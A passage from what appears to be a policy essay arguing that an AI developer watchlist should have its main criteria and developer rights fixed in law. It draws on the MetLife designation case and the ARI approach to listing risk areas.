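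MetLife's case shows that written guidance can protect a company, because a judge can hold the regulator to it. The later changes show how easily a regulator can remove that protection. An AI watchlist would be more stable if the law itself fixed the main criteria and the developer's rights, and left only the numbers to the regulator. ARI does something similar by writing its five areas of risk into the law, so that officials can add to them but not remove any. However, a legislature may be slow to remove a criterion that has stopped working. Whenever the criteria change, the regulator should reassess every listed developer under the new ones, even though this would create a lot of work at once.
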